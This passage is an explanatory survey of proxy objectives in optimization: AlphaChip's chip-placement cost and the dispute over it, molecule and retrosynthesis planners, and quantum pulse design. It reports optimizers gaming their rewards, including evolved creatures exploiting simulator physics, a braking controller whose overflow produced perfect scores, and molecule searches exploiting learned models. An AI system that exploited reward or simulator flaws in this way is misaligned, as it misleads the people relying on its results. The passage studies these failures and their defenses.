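In AlphaChip's first paper, Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their layouts with those of RePlAce, a program that treats components as electric charges that repel one another. On one block, RePlAce's layout used less wire than AlphaChip's (18.8 meters versus 20.8), but its latest signal was 193 picoseconds late, compared with 11 picoseconds for AlphaChip's.

### AlphaChip's proxy cost

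AlphaChip adds two more terms to wirelength. It first divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. Once the policy network has placed the macros at the centers of grid cells, a quick approximate method places the clusters. From this rough layout, the program calculates

cost = wirelength + 0.5 · density + 0.5 · congestion

and gives the agent the negative of the cost as its reward. Wirelength here is a rescaled estimate. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion estimates the demand for wiring compared with the space available. The weights are those used by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a study that they first posted in 2023 and greatly expanded for a version that a journal accepted in December 2025. The default weight for density in Google's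 published code is 1, but Google engineers advised them to use 0.5.

For one AlphaChip layout of BlackParrot, a larger open-source processor, the three terms were 0.066, 0.755 and 1.053, for a total cost of 0.970. Wirelength accounted for only about 7% of the total.

The formula penalizes congestion and density but sets no limit on either. An agent can improve its score by adding 0.02 congestion if that reduces wirelength by more than 0.01. In the finished chip, congestion works more like the bitrate limit in video. Too much of it makes a layout impossible to route, but once the wires fit, reducing it further may bring little benefit.

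Other requirements are absolute, such as the rule that macros can't overlap or extend past the edge of the chip. Zhou and colleagues' agent can't break this rule, because the program masks every illegal position before the agent chooses. Wang, Geng and colleagues note in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) that two early successors to AlphaChip only penalized density, so macros could overlap during training. Later agents such as MaskPlace and ChiPFormer used masks.

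AlphaChip's code also gives a fixed negative reward for an infeasible layout. According to Cheng and colleagues, Google changed this reward from −1 to −4 between the two versions they tested. Under the old value, an agent could have done better by failing than by producing a legal layout with a cost of 1.2, which earns −1.2. AlphaTensor's designers had to close a similar loophole for unfinished games. Ordinary costs in the study are below 2, so the new value removes the incentive to fail. Nobody has reported that an agent exploited the old value.

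Designers can also set a limit on congestion, as *MaskPlace* (2022) does. On one test circuit, lowering the limit made the estimated wires longer. The agent met a limit of 40 or more in all five runs but could hardly meet a stricter one, because the wires have to take up some space. With a hard limit, designers don't have to choose how much weight to give congestion, but they do have to know what level is achievable.

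### Thirty good layouts of one design

To test whether the proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished chip, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and ran each through a commercial design tool to the end of routing. They used Kendall's correlation coefficient to compare the layouts' ranking by proxy cost with their ranking by final result. Two layouts agree if the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result. The coefficient is the share of the 435 pairs that agree minus the share that disagree, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

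| Term | Routed wirelength | Power | Area | Worst negative slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength | 0.355 | 0.222 | 0.046 | −0.002 | 0.019 |
| Congestion | 0.297 | 0.251 | 0.053 | 0.116 | 0.149 |
| Density | 0.299 | 0.299 | −0.055 | −0.039 | 0.023 |
| Whole proxy cost | 0.402 | 0.320 | 0.058 | 0.051 | 0.090 |

A coefficient of 0.355 means that the wirelength term ranked about 68% of pairs correctly by routed wirelength. It ranked 61% correctly by power and 50% by timing, which is no better than chance. The combined cost did slightly better than wirelength alone on every measure. Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing this cost is not a sound way to design chips.

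With only 30 layouts, the coefficient for two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The correlations with routed wirelength are therefore probably real, but the 0.222 for power could be chance, and a modest correlation with timing could have gone unnoticed.

The correlation between cost and quality is also lower among low-cost layouts alone. Suppose the ordinary correlation is 0.8 across all layouts. If cost varies only a quarter as much among the low-cost layouts, and the scatter around the trend stays the same, the correlation there is 0.32. Cost still has the same effect on quality, but the differences in cost are now small compared with everything else that affects the chip.

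This range still matters most to an optimizer, because a search discards the bad layouts early, while the proxy is a good guide, and then spends most of its effort choosing among layouts with similar low costs. If the proxy ranks those layouts poorly, much of the winner's lead over the runners-up is error. This is the selection effect behind the optimizer's curse.

A low correlation between proxy cost and chip quality doesn't by itself show whether further optimization is harmful. Among layouts whose proxy cost is already low, those with an even lower cost could be better, about the same or worse. The only way to tell is to fully evaluate the winning layouts from both short and long searches.

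Other results in the same paper suggest a closer link with timing. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same Ariane design. The final cost varied only from 0.934 to 0.965, but total negative slack varied from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the layout with the lower cost also had less total negative slack, which gives a coefficient of 0.72. For ten runs of another method on that design, the same was true in 29 of 45 pairs, which gives 0.29. Nine or ten runs are too few for a firm estimate, but the 0.72 is hard to reconcile with the 0.09 in the table. An earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, on a version of Ariane in an older manufacturing technology, also found a stronger link between cost and worst negative slack. How well the proxy predicts timing seems to depend on which layouts are in the sample.

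### Low cost, late signals

The proxy can rank layouts from different methods very badly. Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with RePlAce, human experts, a commercial placer from the company Cadence, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is an older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps the improvements, and accepts some bad changes early on to avoid getting stuck. Their annealing program and AlphaChip both minimize the proxy cost. These are the results for BlackParrot in a 45-nanometer technology:

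| Layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire | Power | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 3,013 ns |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 1,487 ns |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 356 ns |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | 4.82 W | 1,203 ns |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 4.49 W | 868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | 322 ns |

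The layout with the lowest cost had the most total negative slack, and the one with the highest cost had the least. The wirelength term was 0.054 for both, so the whole difference in cost came from density and congestion. Congestion added heavily to the cost of the human expert's layout but caused no routing failure, and the commercial tool routed both layouts without violating any manufacturing rules.

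This example is unusually stark, but the pattern holds across the study's two large designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. In all six cases, the human expert's layout had a higher proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but shorter routed wires, lower power and better timing. Some of the mismatch may come from the rough method that places clusters of standard cells before the program calculates the cost, since the commercial tool later places the individual cells much more carefully.

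ChiPBench, a benchmark by Wang, Geng and colleagues, tests other placers in a similar way. The team ran six of them on open-source circuits, completed each design with OpenROAD, a free set of design tools, and compared the results with those from OpenROAD's own macro placer. In the table, OpenROAD's result is 1, and lower is better in every column.

| Placer | HPWL, macros only | HPWL, all components | Routed wirelength | Total negative slack |
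|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.027 | 1.099 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 0.976 | 1.024 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 0.892 | 0.950 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.044 | 1.097 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 0.974 | 1.059 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.119 | 1.148 | 0.978 |

The first column is a shortcut popular in recent research. It counts only the wires between macros, so a program can calculate it before placing any standard cells. WireMask-EA reduced this number by 35% but produced 10% more routed wire than OpenROAD. In the team's analysis, HPWL for all components predicted routed wirelength very well, while the macros-only version predicted it weakly. Much of the trouble with wirelength therefore comes from calculating it before the standard cells are placed.

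But even the length of the routed wires was only weakly related to timing. AutoDMP had the shortest wires but the most total negative slack, while MaskPlace had the longest wires and the least total negative slack. On Ariane, AutoDMP's layout had 17% less routed wire than OpenROAD's but more than three times the total negative slack. Wang, Geng and colleagues explain that the design tools added fewer buffers (small circuits that strengthen a signal) during timing repair on AutoDMP's layout. That saved area and power but left more signals late.

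The benchmark has 20 circuits, but only eight contain macros, so the macro results come from a small sample. It also leaves out AlphaChip, so the table is evidence about wirelength as a target but provides little evidence about AlphaChip's mix of three terms.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

A 2021 paper in *Nature* said that in under six hours, the method produced layouts superior or comparable to those of human designers in power, performance and area. Google published code for the method in January 2022. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, reported that simulated annealing and human experts did better than the method. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a critique that drew on this study and an unpublished one from inside Google. He accused the *Nature* team of cherry-picking and other questionable research practices.

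*Nature* announced in September 2023 that it was investigating the paper. A year later, it removed that notice and published an addendum by the authors clarifying their methods. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny Markov's accusations and report that *Nature* found "little that actually needs correcting". They also object that Markov did not disclose co-writing the unpublished study or working for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and her co-authors also have a stake, because they created or oversaw AlphaChip, as does Kahng, who helped develop RePlAce.

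Goldie and colleagues' technical objections concern how Kahng's group ran AlphaChip in 2023. The most important is that the group skipped pre-training, in which the agent practices on other chip blocks before laying out the target block. They write that on Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to get close to what a pre-trained one produced in six. They compare the omission to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The updated study tried to answer each objection.

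| | *Nature* paper | 2023 study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On 20 chip blocks | None | Google's pre-trained model, and the group's own |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training iterations | – | 200 | 400 |
| Technology | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues argue that eight processors are enough, because they used the same batch size as the *Nature* paper and matched Google's published score for Ariane. They also cite a paper by Google researchers to argue that more programs collecting experience would speed up training without improving the result.

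In the new tests, simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases and shorter routed wires in seven. Cadence's placer had the shortest routed wires in eight. On the 45-nanometer BlackParrot, the pre-trained AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900, and Cadence's placer fewer than three. Pre-training did not make learning noticeably faster on Ariane, which contradicts Goldie and colleagues' account. On a test design with 532 macros, the agent failed to learn from scratch but succeeded with pre-training, though simulated annealing still did better.

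Google's strongest evidence comes from production. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used AlphaChip layouts for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its TPU chips, and for seven blocks of its Axion processor. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after the measurements favored them. In a blind internal test in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 with three ties and another 15 to 1 with four ties, but the software licenses prohibit publishing the details. Engineers responsible for an expensive chip have good reasons to reject a bad layout, so these results deserve weight. But outsiders can't check them, and Cheng and colleagues write that as of November 2025, no one else had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results.

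Both accounts could be accurate for the chips each side tested. Google pre-trained its model on its own TPU blocks and used it on similar ones, while Kahng's group tested it on public processor designs. The public evidence does not show that AlphaChip beats a well-made older method on an unfamiliar chip.

Simulated annealing and AlphaChip minimize the same proxy cost in these tests, so a lower value shows which method optimizes the proxy better but doesn't establish that its chip is better. The pre-trained AlphaChip usually had a higher proxy cost than simulated annealing, yet it had less total negative slack in five of the nine cases in Cheng and colleagues' table (their text counts six). More pre-training and computing would probably lower AlphaChip's proxy cost, but they wouldn't make the proxy a better predictor of timing.

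Production use doesn't validate the proxy either. If engineers check the final measurements before accepting a layout, the proxy only has to lead to some good candidates, and the engineers can reject the rest. Goldie and colleagues call the 2023 correlation study flawed, but they acknowledge that the formula may need adjusting for older technologies. In chips below 10 nanometers, routing problems appear at lower densities, so the formula should penalize the same density more there than in an older chip.

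### Tree search, and a choice after routing

Unlike AlphaChip, the later placer EfficientPlace uses tree search to guide its policy network. It also places the macros one at a time. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of its success to these two features and less to the policy. Its reward is still HPWL, and on one circuit Zhou and colleagues found that congestion in its best layout did not fall steadily as HPWL improved.

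Zhou and colleagues designed DiversePlace for cases where the proxy can't identify the best layout. The agent tries to find several good layouts that differ from one another, so that slower tools can choose among them later. It first trains on wirelength alone and records its best HPWL. It then earns a bonus for placing the macros, especially the large ones, far from their positions in earlier good layouts. Only layouts within 5% of the best HPWL qualify, so if the best is 100, a layout with 106 earns no bonus however unusual it is. Without this condition, the agent could earn the bonus for unusual layouts with poor wirelength.

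The team then tested both agents on Ariane. For each agent, they took the 20 layouts with the lowest HPWL from each of three training runs and ran them all through routing in OpenROAD.

| | EfficientPlace | DiversePlace |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts that completed the process | 52 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Layouts good in both speed and routed wirelength | 11 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Clock speed, layout with the lowest HPWL | 182.25 MHz | 182.65 MHz |
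| Clock speed, fastest of the 20 | 183.73 MHz | 184.19 MHz |

Eight of EfficientPlace's 60 layouts never became complete designs, even though their low HPWL had ranked them among its best. A search that returns only one layout has no alternative if that layout fails.

A "good" layout in the second row is at least as good as EfficientPlace's median in both respects. DiversePlace produced nearly twice as many good layouts as EfficientPlace, but this barely improved the layout finally chosen. For both agents, picking the fastest layout after routing instead of the one with the lowest HPWL raised the clock speed by about 0.8%. When both agents' layouts were picked this way, DiversePlace's advantage was only about 0.25%. The check after routing helped more than the extra variety, and any placer that can produce several candidates could use it.

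Uchendu and colleagues also measured results after routing, but only once the search was over. In their system, VeoPlace, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) receives pictures of earlier layouts with their scores and suggests regions for the macros. DREAMPlace, a fast conventional placer, then produces a layout that stays close to the suggestions. The score is HPWL after DREAMPlace has placed all the standard cells and removed overlaps, which is the more reliable version of HPWL in the ChiPBench results. A run evaluates 2,000 layouts and takes one to five days on one graphics processor. With the model's suggestions, DREAMPlace's HPWL fell by 0.5% to 4.4% on eight large circuits.

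The team then completed four other designs with OpenROAD. VeoPlace had the smallest area on all four and the shortest routed wires on three. Uchendu and colleagues also report that its total negative slack was the best or tied for the best on all four, but three of the designs hardly test this. On one, almost every method met all the deadlines. On another, every method left exactly one signal late. On the third, every method left 259,747 signals late, the worst of them by about 150 nanoseconds, so evidently none could meet the target.

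Only Ariane, the fourth design, separates the methods:

| Placer | Routed wirelength | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|
| DREAMPlace | 5.93 m | 645 ns |
| VeoPlace with DREAMPlace | 5.98 m | 549 ns |
| Hier-RTLMP | 6.91 m | 719 ns |
| EGPlace | 7.12 m | 1,431 ns |
| LaMPlace | 7.49 m | 1,259 ns |
| WireMask-EA | 7.51 m | 2,002 ns |

Wirelength is a fairly good guide to timing here, unlike in ChiPBench's results for the same processor. The three layouts with the shortest wires also have the least total negative slack. But VeoPlace has 15% less total negative slack than DREAMPlace, even though its wirelength is slightly longer (by less than 1%). Both figures come from averages of only three runs. Wirelength was enough to rule out the weaker placers on this design, but choosing between the best two required a timing measurement.

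## Simulators and learned models that a search can exploit

Chip designers can finish a layout and measure it, even if that takes days. Testing a new molecule or a new control signal for a quantum computer requires a laboratory experiment, so designers often use a simulator to compute the final score. A search can then score well by finding a real solution or by exploiting a mistake in the simulator.

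Some agents avoid this problem by running the real system during training. MuZero-RC plans in a learned model but gets its reward from the actual encoder, and AlphaDev's network learns from running times on real processors. A chemistry planner can't do the same, as Segler, Preuss and Waller (2017) explain in *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses*. Testing a single reaction takes either a lab experiment or a quantum-chemical calculation, which is usually even slower, so the planner can't learn from millions of practice games.

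### How an overestimate attracts the search

Suppose a planner uses AlphaZero's selection rule to choose among three branches, A, B and C. The policy network assigns all three the same probability, the constant c is 1.25, and every simulation returns the simulator's value for the branch. The simulator's values are accurate for A and B but far too high for C.

| Branch | True value | Simulator's value | Visits in a search of 64 | Visits in a search of 6,400 |
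|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 11 | 161 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 | 108 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 45 | 6,131 |

C gets 70% of the visits in the short search and 96% in the long one. The extra simulations all repeat the same mistake, so they don't reveal it. If the simulator also produces the final score, training reinforces the value of 0.80.

Small errors matter too, because a search that compares many plans tends to pick those with favorable errors. Errors also grow with the length of a plan. A model that overstates a quantity by 2% at each step overstates it by 10% after five steps and by 49% after 20. MuZero's training compares predictions with real outcomes over only five steps, so longer plans depend on predictions that training never directly corrected. Each error can also lead the plan into states less like the training data, where the next prediction may be worse.

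### Free energy in simulated physics

The clearest documented exploits come from evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of designs and breeds from the ones that score highest. It keeps designs that the simulator overrates, as tree search does, although it didn't come from game playing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts from the researchers involved.

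In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each short time step. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which let them swim unrealistically fast.

A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Under Euler's method, its energy is multiplied at every step by

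1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. For a slow oscillation with ωΔt = 0.01, the energy rises by about 1% over 100 steps, which nobody would notice. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy rises by 170%. The simulator was accurate enough for ordinary movements, but selection favored creatures that made extraordinary ones.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with so few cells that their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes sent the robots vibrating across the floor. The team fixed this by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator calculated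 the time step.

Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalized high forces on the aircraft and pilot. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers that braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store. The program sometimes recorded it as zero, so the worst possible landing received a perfect score.

Fixing one flaw in a model can leave others for a search to exploit. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The next search found an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

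Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection shows that simulator exploitation happens but not how often. Nobody appears to have documented an AlphaZero-style agent exploiting a physics simulator in this way. This is only mildly reassuring, because discovering an exploit requires comparing the agent's solutions with reality, and many studies never test solutions outside the simulation.

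### A filter trained on invented failures

Chemists plan how to make a molecule by working backward, a method called retrosynthesis. They imagine breaking the molecule into simpler ones, then breaking those down, until they reach materials they can buy. Segler and colleagues turned this into a single-player game. A position is a set of molecules still to be made, and a move replaces one of them with possible ingredients. The player wins when every molecule in the set is on a list of 423,731 available building blocks.

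Their program follows AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, in combining tree search with neural networks. A policy network chooses among 301,671 transformation rules extracted automatically from 12.4 million published reactions. The search considers at most 50 of the network's suggestions for each molecule. A smaller, faster network plays positions out to the end to estimate their value.

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but a transformation rule that worked for one molecule may fail for another. For example, a different part of the molecule might react first, or a bulky group might block the reaction. Segler and colleagues therefore added a third network, the in-scope filter, which predicts whether each proposed reaction would work. The search treats only the reactions that pass this filter as legal moves.

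The filter needed examples of failed reactions, which chemists rarely publish, so the team generated 100 million. For 30 million of them, a program applied the rules to the ingredients of published reactions and counted every product other than the published one as a failure. The program made the other 70 million by pairing reactions with products that didn't belong to them.

In a test on reactions published after the training data ended, the filter rated a randomly chosen published reaction above a randomly chosen generated failure 99% of the time. But the same procedure generated the failures in both the test and the training set. Many of them may be easier to recognize than a plausible reaction that fails in the lab, and some may be reactions that would work but that nobody had reported. The filter also ignores temperature, catalysts and other conditions, because searching for suitable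 conditions at every step would have taken too long.

Even with an accurate filter, longer routes are more likely to contain a bad step. Suppose 10 of the 50 proposed reactions would work, and the filter accepts 95% of those and 2% of the rest. On average, it then passes 9.5 good reactions and 0.8 bad ones. If the planner picked at random from the accepted reactions at each step, a six-step route would have a 38% chance of containing at least one bad step.

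The reward adds little protection against bad reactions. It is highest when the search reaches building blocks, and it is adjusted to favor short routes and steps to which the policy network assigns a high probability. Under the published formula, a six-step route whose steps each have a probability of 0.1 gets a reward about 80% as large as one whose steps each have a probability of 0.9. The main safeguards are the filter and the limit of 50 suggestions.

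### The blind test with chemists

The program found routes for 95% of 497 test molecules, with three attempts of up to five minutes each. This only means that the routes ended in available materials, so Segler and colleagues also asked 45 graduate-level chemists in Germany and China to judge the routes. Neither the chemists nor the people running the test knew where each route came from.

In the first test, the chemists compared the program's routes to nine molecules with published routes of the same length. They chose the program's route in 57.0% of 128 comparisons and the published one in 43.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The result makes a strong preference for the published routes unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the routes were equally good.

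In the second test, the chemists preferred the program's routes to those of an older search method in 68.2% of 129 comparisons. The older method used the same rules but had neither the policy network nor the filter, so the test can't separate the filter's contribution from those of the policy network and the tree search.

The chemists judged the routes on paper, and Segler and colleagues don't report making any of the molecules. Expert judgment is still a useful held-out metric, but it is imperfect. Segler and colleagues note that even the best chemists' predictions can fail.

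### Routes that count as solved

*Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) reports that many later planners dropped the filter. The usual measure counts a molecule as solved if the route ends in materials from a supplier's catalog, whether or not the reactions in between would work. The paper criticizes the field for assuming, without testing, that the networks proposing the reactions have learned which reactions are feasible. The main alternative checks whether a planner reproduces a known route, which penalizes good new routes.

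*Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* (2026) compared three planning methods that solved exactly the same molecules in a test set called Retro190, so the usual measure would have rated them equal. The study then checked every reaction with a forward model, which predicts what a set of ingredients would produce. The share of molecules with a route that passed at every step was 51.1% for one method, 59.5% for another and 62.6% for the third.

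A forward model used as a verifier can also be wrong, so a route it accepts may still fail when tested. If the same verifier both guides the planner's search and grades its routes, part of any improvement could come from reactions that the verifier wrongly accepts. A second verifier trained on different data could help detect this.

Another recent planner, *Solvent* (2026), uses a language model to choose the steps. One of its early routes began with purchasable materials but failed a validity check because the first step didn't account for one of the nitrogen atoms. After further training, the model's route protected a reactive part of the molecule with a temporary chemical group and removed the group in the last step. The paper describes reliable checking of whole routes as an open problem.

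Checking whether a reaction is feasible is difficult partly because "feasible" has several meanings. *FREA* (2026), a benchmark with reactions judged by experts, finds four in the literature: a database contains the reaction, a forward model predicts it, similar reactions are known, or a chemist can carry it out. A planner could propose a reaction that meets the first three definitions but fails in the lab.

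Some systems still use filters. *From concept to chemistry* describes a system that plans the synthesis of unusual amino acids and uses a forward model trained on 18.7 million reactions to score each step of a finished route. This scoring catches bad routes before a chemist tries them, but it doesn't direct the planner toward better ones, as a filter inside the search would.

These studies document infeasible steps, which is not quite the same as exploitation. Comparing the routes a retrosynthesis planner finds in short and long searches could reveal exploitation, but no one seems to have done this.

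### When an independent model disagrees

A molecule's predicted activity against a disease is easier to test for exploitation, because a second model can score the same molecule. In 2019 Renz and colleagues ran this test on three small public data sets, each for a different protein that drugs target. They split each data set in half and trained three models of the same type. The search maximized the first model's score. The second model was trained on the same half as the first but with a different random seed, and the third was trained on the other half. If the search were finding active molecules, all three scores should have risen together.

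The first score rose while the other two lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the model whose score it was optimizing. They used a genetic algorithm, a network similar to a language model, and a particle swarm, so they did not test tree search.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They set aside some real molecules, added close variants of them, and scored them all with each model. The models' scores already differed before any search took place. On the data for EGFR, a protein involved in some cancers, the molecules that the first model scored highest got 0.5 to 0.6 from it but less than 0.2 from the model trained on the other half of the data.

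Langevin and colleagues then calculated how low the control scores should be, given this disagreement. The control scores from the searches were no lower than expected. The searches might still have exploited the model, but the results can be explained without assuming that they did. The data sets had only 667 to 842 molecules, of which as few as 40 were active, so each model had probably learned different chance patterns from its sample.

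The winning molecule's score is too high under either explanation, so the difference between them matters less to someone who plans to make the molecule than to someone choosing a remedy. When Langevin and colleagues used more consistent models and started the search from molecules like those in the training data, the control scores rose along with the optimized score.

But some of the molecules still made no sense to a chemist, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings or long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds. The models' predictions for these molecules agreed, perhaps because none of the models had been trained on anything similar and all of them represented molecules in the same way. When models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence that a molecule would work.

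### Tree search for drugs and solar materials

*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search. The program writes a molecule as a string of characters, and a neural network generates possible continuations. The reward combined three learned predictions: activity against EGFR, stability in the body and the ability to cross cell membranes.

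All three predicted values improved during the search, while the molecules became less and less similar to those in the models' training data. The final molecules looked very different from known EGFR drugs. Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking, and it probably was, since learned models are often unreliable far from their training data. But the researchers measured only the distance from that data. They didn't test the molecules or score them with an independent model, so the study doesn't show that the predictions were wrong.

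In *Symmetry-constrained generation of diverse low-bandgap molecules with Monte Carlo tree search*, Subramanian, Damewood and colleagues (2025) looked for molecules with a low bandgap, which absorb low-energy light, for use in solar cells and infrared sensors. Their reward came from a network trained to predict the results of TD-DFT, a quantum-chemistry method. In earlier work, they had found that training tended to exploit such a predictor outside the range of its data. In this study, they also checked the results with physics calculations.

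To prevent this, they ran TD-DFT on molecules that the search produced and retrained the network on the results. They repeated this until the typical error was about 0.3 electronvolts. TD-DFT then confirmed most of the predicted improvement in the final molecules, which had much lower bandgaps than most of those in the original data. The best of the selected examples had a bandgap of 0.731 electronvolts, compared with 0.887 for the lowest in the initial training set.

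The search often linked parts of a molecule with long chains of alternating single and double bonds. Such chains lower the calculated bandgap, but they can also make a molecule waste the energy it absorbs. TD-DFT is known to predict this loss poorly, so Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that some of the designs may not work as intended. This is the closest documented case of a tree search settling on designs that may score too highly in a simulator, but no one has made the molecules to check.

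### Docking scores and greasy molecules

Docking programs estimate how strongly a molecule binds to a protein by trying out positions for it and adding up the contacts. A larger or greasier molecule can make more contacts, whether or not it would be a good drug. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of AI in drug design, warns that an agent may therefore add long, flexible chains to a molecule, which raise its docking score but make it harder to produce and less able to enter cells.

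*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) showed the problem by optimizing molecules for docking score alone. The best-scoring molecules were greasy and would tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. The paper calls docking "highly exploitable". This experiment was a single run and did not use tree search.

Docking is also noisy, since repeated runs on the same molecule and protein can give different scores. *PMO-Dock* (2026) points out that this noise is a particular risk when a molecule should bind to one protein but not to another. If the program fails to find a good position for the molecule in the second protein, the molecule appears not to bind there and gets a higher reward. Three ordinary docking runs gave more stable scores than one run with twice the effort.

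In *From Tokens to Blocks* (2026), a tree search builds molecules from fragments and runs the docking program only on those that pass simple property checks. The others get a penalty. The checks are mainly meant to avoid wasting computation, but they can also exclude many molecules that docking would overrate. The search may still exploit errors in the docking scores of molecules that pass.

### AlphaZero on a simulated quantum computer

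To carry out an operation on a quantum computer, engineers send a precisely shaped pulse to its qubits. Dalgaard, Motzoi and colleagues (2019), in *Global optimization of quantum dynamics with AlphaZero deep exploration*, used AlphaZero to design pulses for an operation that links two superconducting qubits. The agent builds a pulse piece by piece. Its only reward comes at the end and is the fidelity, a number that measures how closely the simulated operation *U* matches the intended one:

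fidelity = |Tr(*U*† *U*_target) / dim|²

A perfect match gives 1. Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, the dagger stands for the conjugate transpose, and dim is the size of the matrix.

The team compared AlphaZero with other methods on three versions of the problem, giving each method 50 hours on the same type of processor.

| Type of pulse | Main competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very short pulses, on or off | Greedy random changes | AlphaZero's error over ten times lower in the best range |
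| Smoothed pulses | GRAPE, which follows the slope of the fidelity | AlphaZero's error over ten times lower at 96 nanoseconds |
| Pulses in flat steps | GRAPE | GRAPE better alone; AlphaZero followed by GRAPE best near 60 nanoseconds |

All of these results come from a simulation, and Dalgaard and colleagues report no test on hardware. Their model leaves out noise and treats each qubit as having exactly two states, although the circuits they describe also have higher energy levels. A pulse that pushed a real qubit into one of those levels would spoil the operation, and strong, abrupt pulses are especially likely to do this. The model can't penalize such pulses for it because it doesn't include the higher levels.

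Small differences between the model and the hardware can cause errors as large as those used to compare the methods. The operation amounts to a 90-degree rotation. By the fidelity formula, a rotation that is off by 1.3% has an error of 1 in 10,000, about the lowest the methods reached for pulses made of flat steps. A pulse with a simulated error of 1 in 10,000 may therefore work no better on the hardware than one with a somewhat higher simulated error.

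AlphaZero also learned to prefer pulses that are nearly the same forward and backward. In the model, reversing a pulse doesn't change the fidelity, and the best pulses tend to be symmetric. This symmetry is a real property of the model, but equipment that distorts pulses may not share it exactly.

The study documents no case of AlphaZero exploiting the simulator, and the equations are a standard approximation. But without a hardware test, the study could not have revealed an exploit. The results show that AlphaZero is good at optimizing simulated pulses, but not how well those pulses would work on a real machine.

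### Varying the simulator

One defense is to run each candidate in several versions of the simulator, with slightly different values for uncertain quantities such as friction or the strength of the link between two qubits. Suppose two pulses have these errors:

| Pulse | Link 2% weaker | Expected strength | Link 2% stronger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40% | 0.01% | 0.40% | 0.27% |
| B | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.07% |

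A search that uses only the expected strength picks A, while one that averages over all three values picks B. Averaging takes three times as many simulations, and B is the worse choice if the expected strength is exactly right. Designers also have to decide how much to vary each quantity. Too little variation lets the exploit keep working, while too much leads the search to favor overly conservative solutions that work tolerably everywhere.

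Varying a simulator's parameters can't reveal an effect that every version leaves out. If every version omits the higher energy levels, a pulse that would wrongly excite those levels in a real device still scores well in all the versions. Cheney's robots might have kept scoring well when friction or weight changed, because their energy came from the length of the time step.

### Pessimistic ensembles

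With learned models, designers can train several and subtract a penalty when they disagree. In this example, the penalty is the standard deviation of the three predictions:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The average favors C and the pessimistic score favors A. The cost is more computation and a bias against unfamiliar designs, including good ones.

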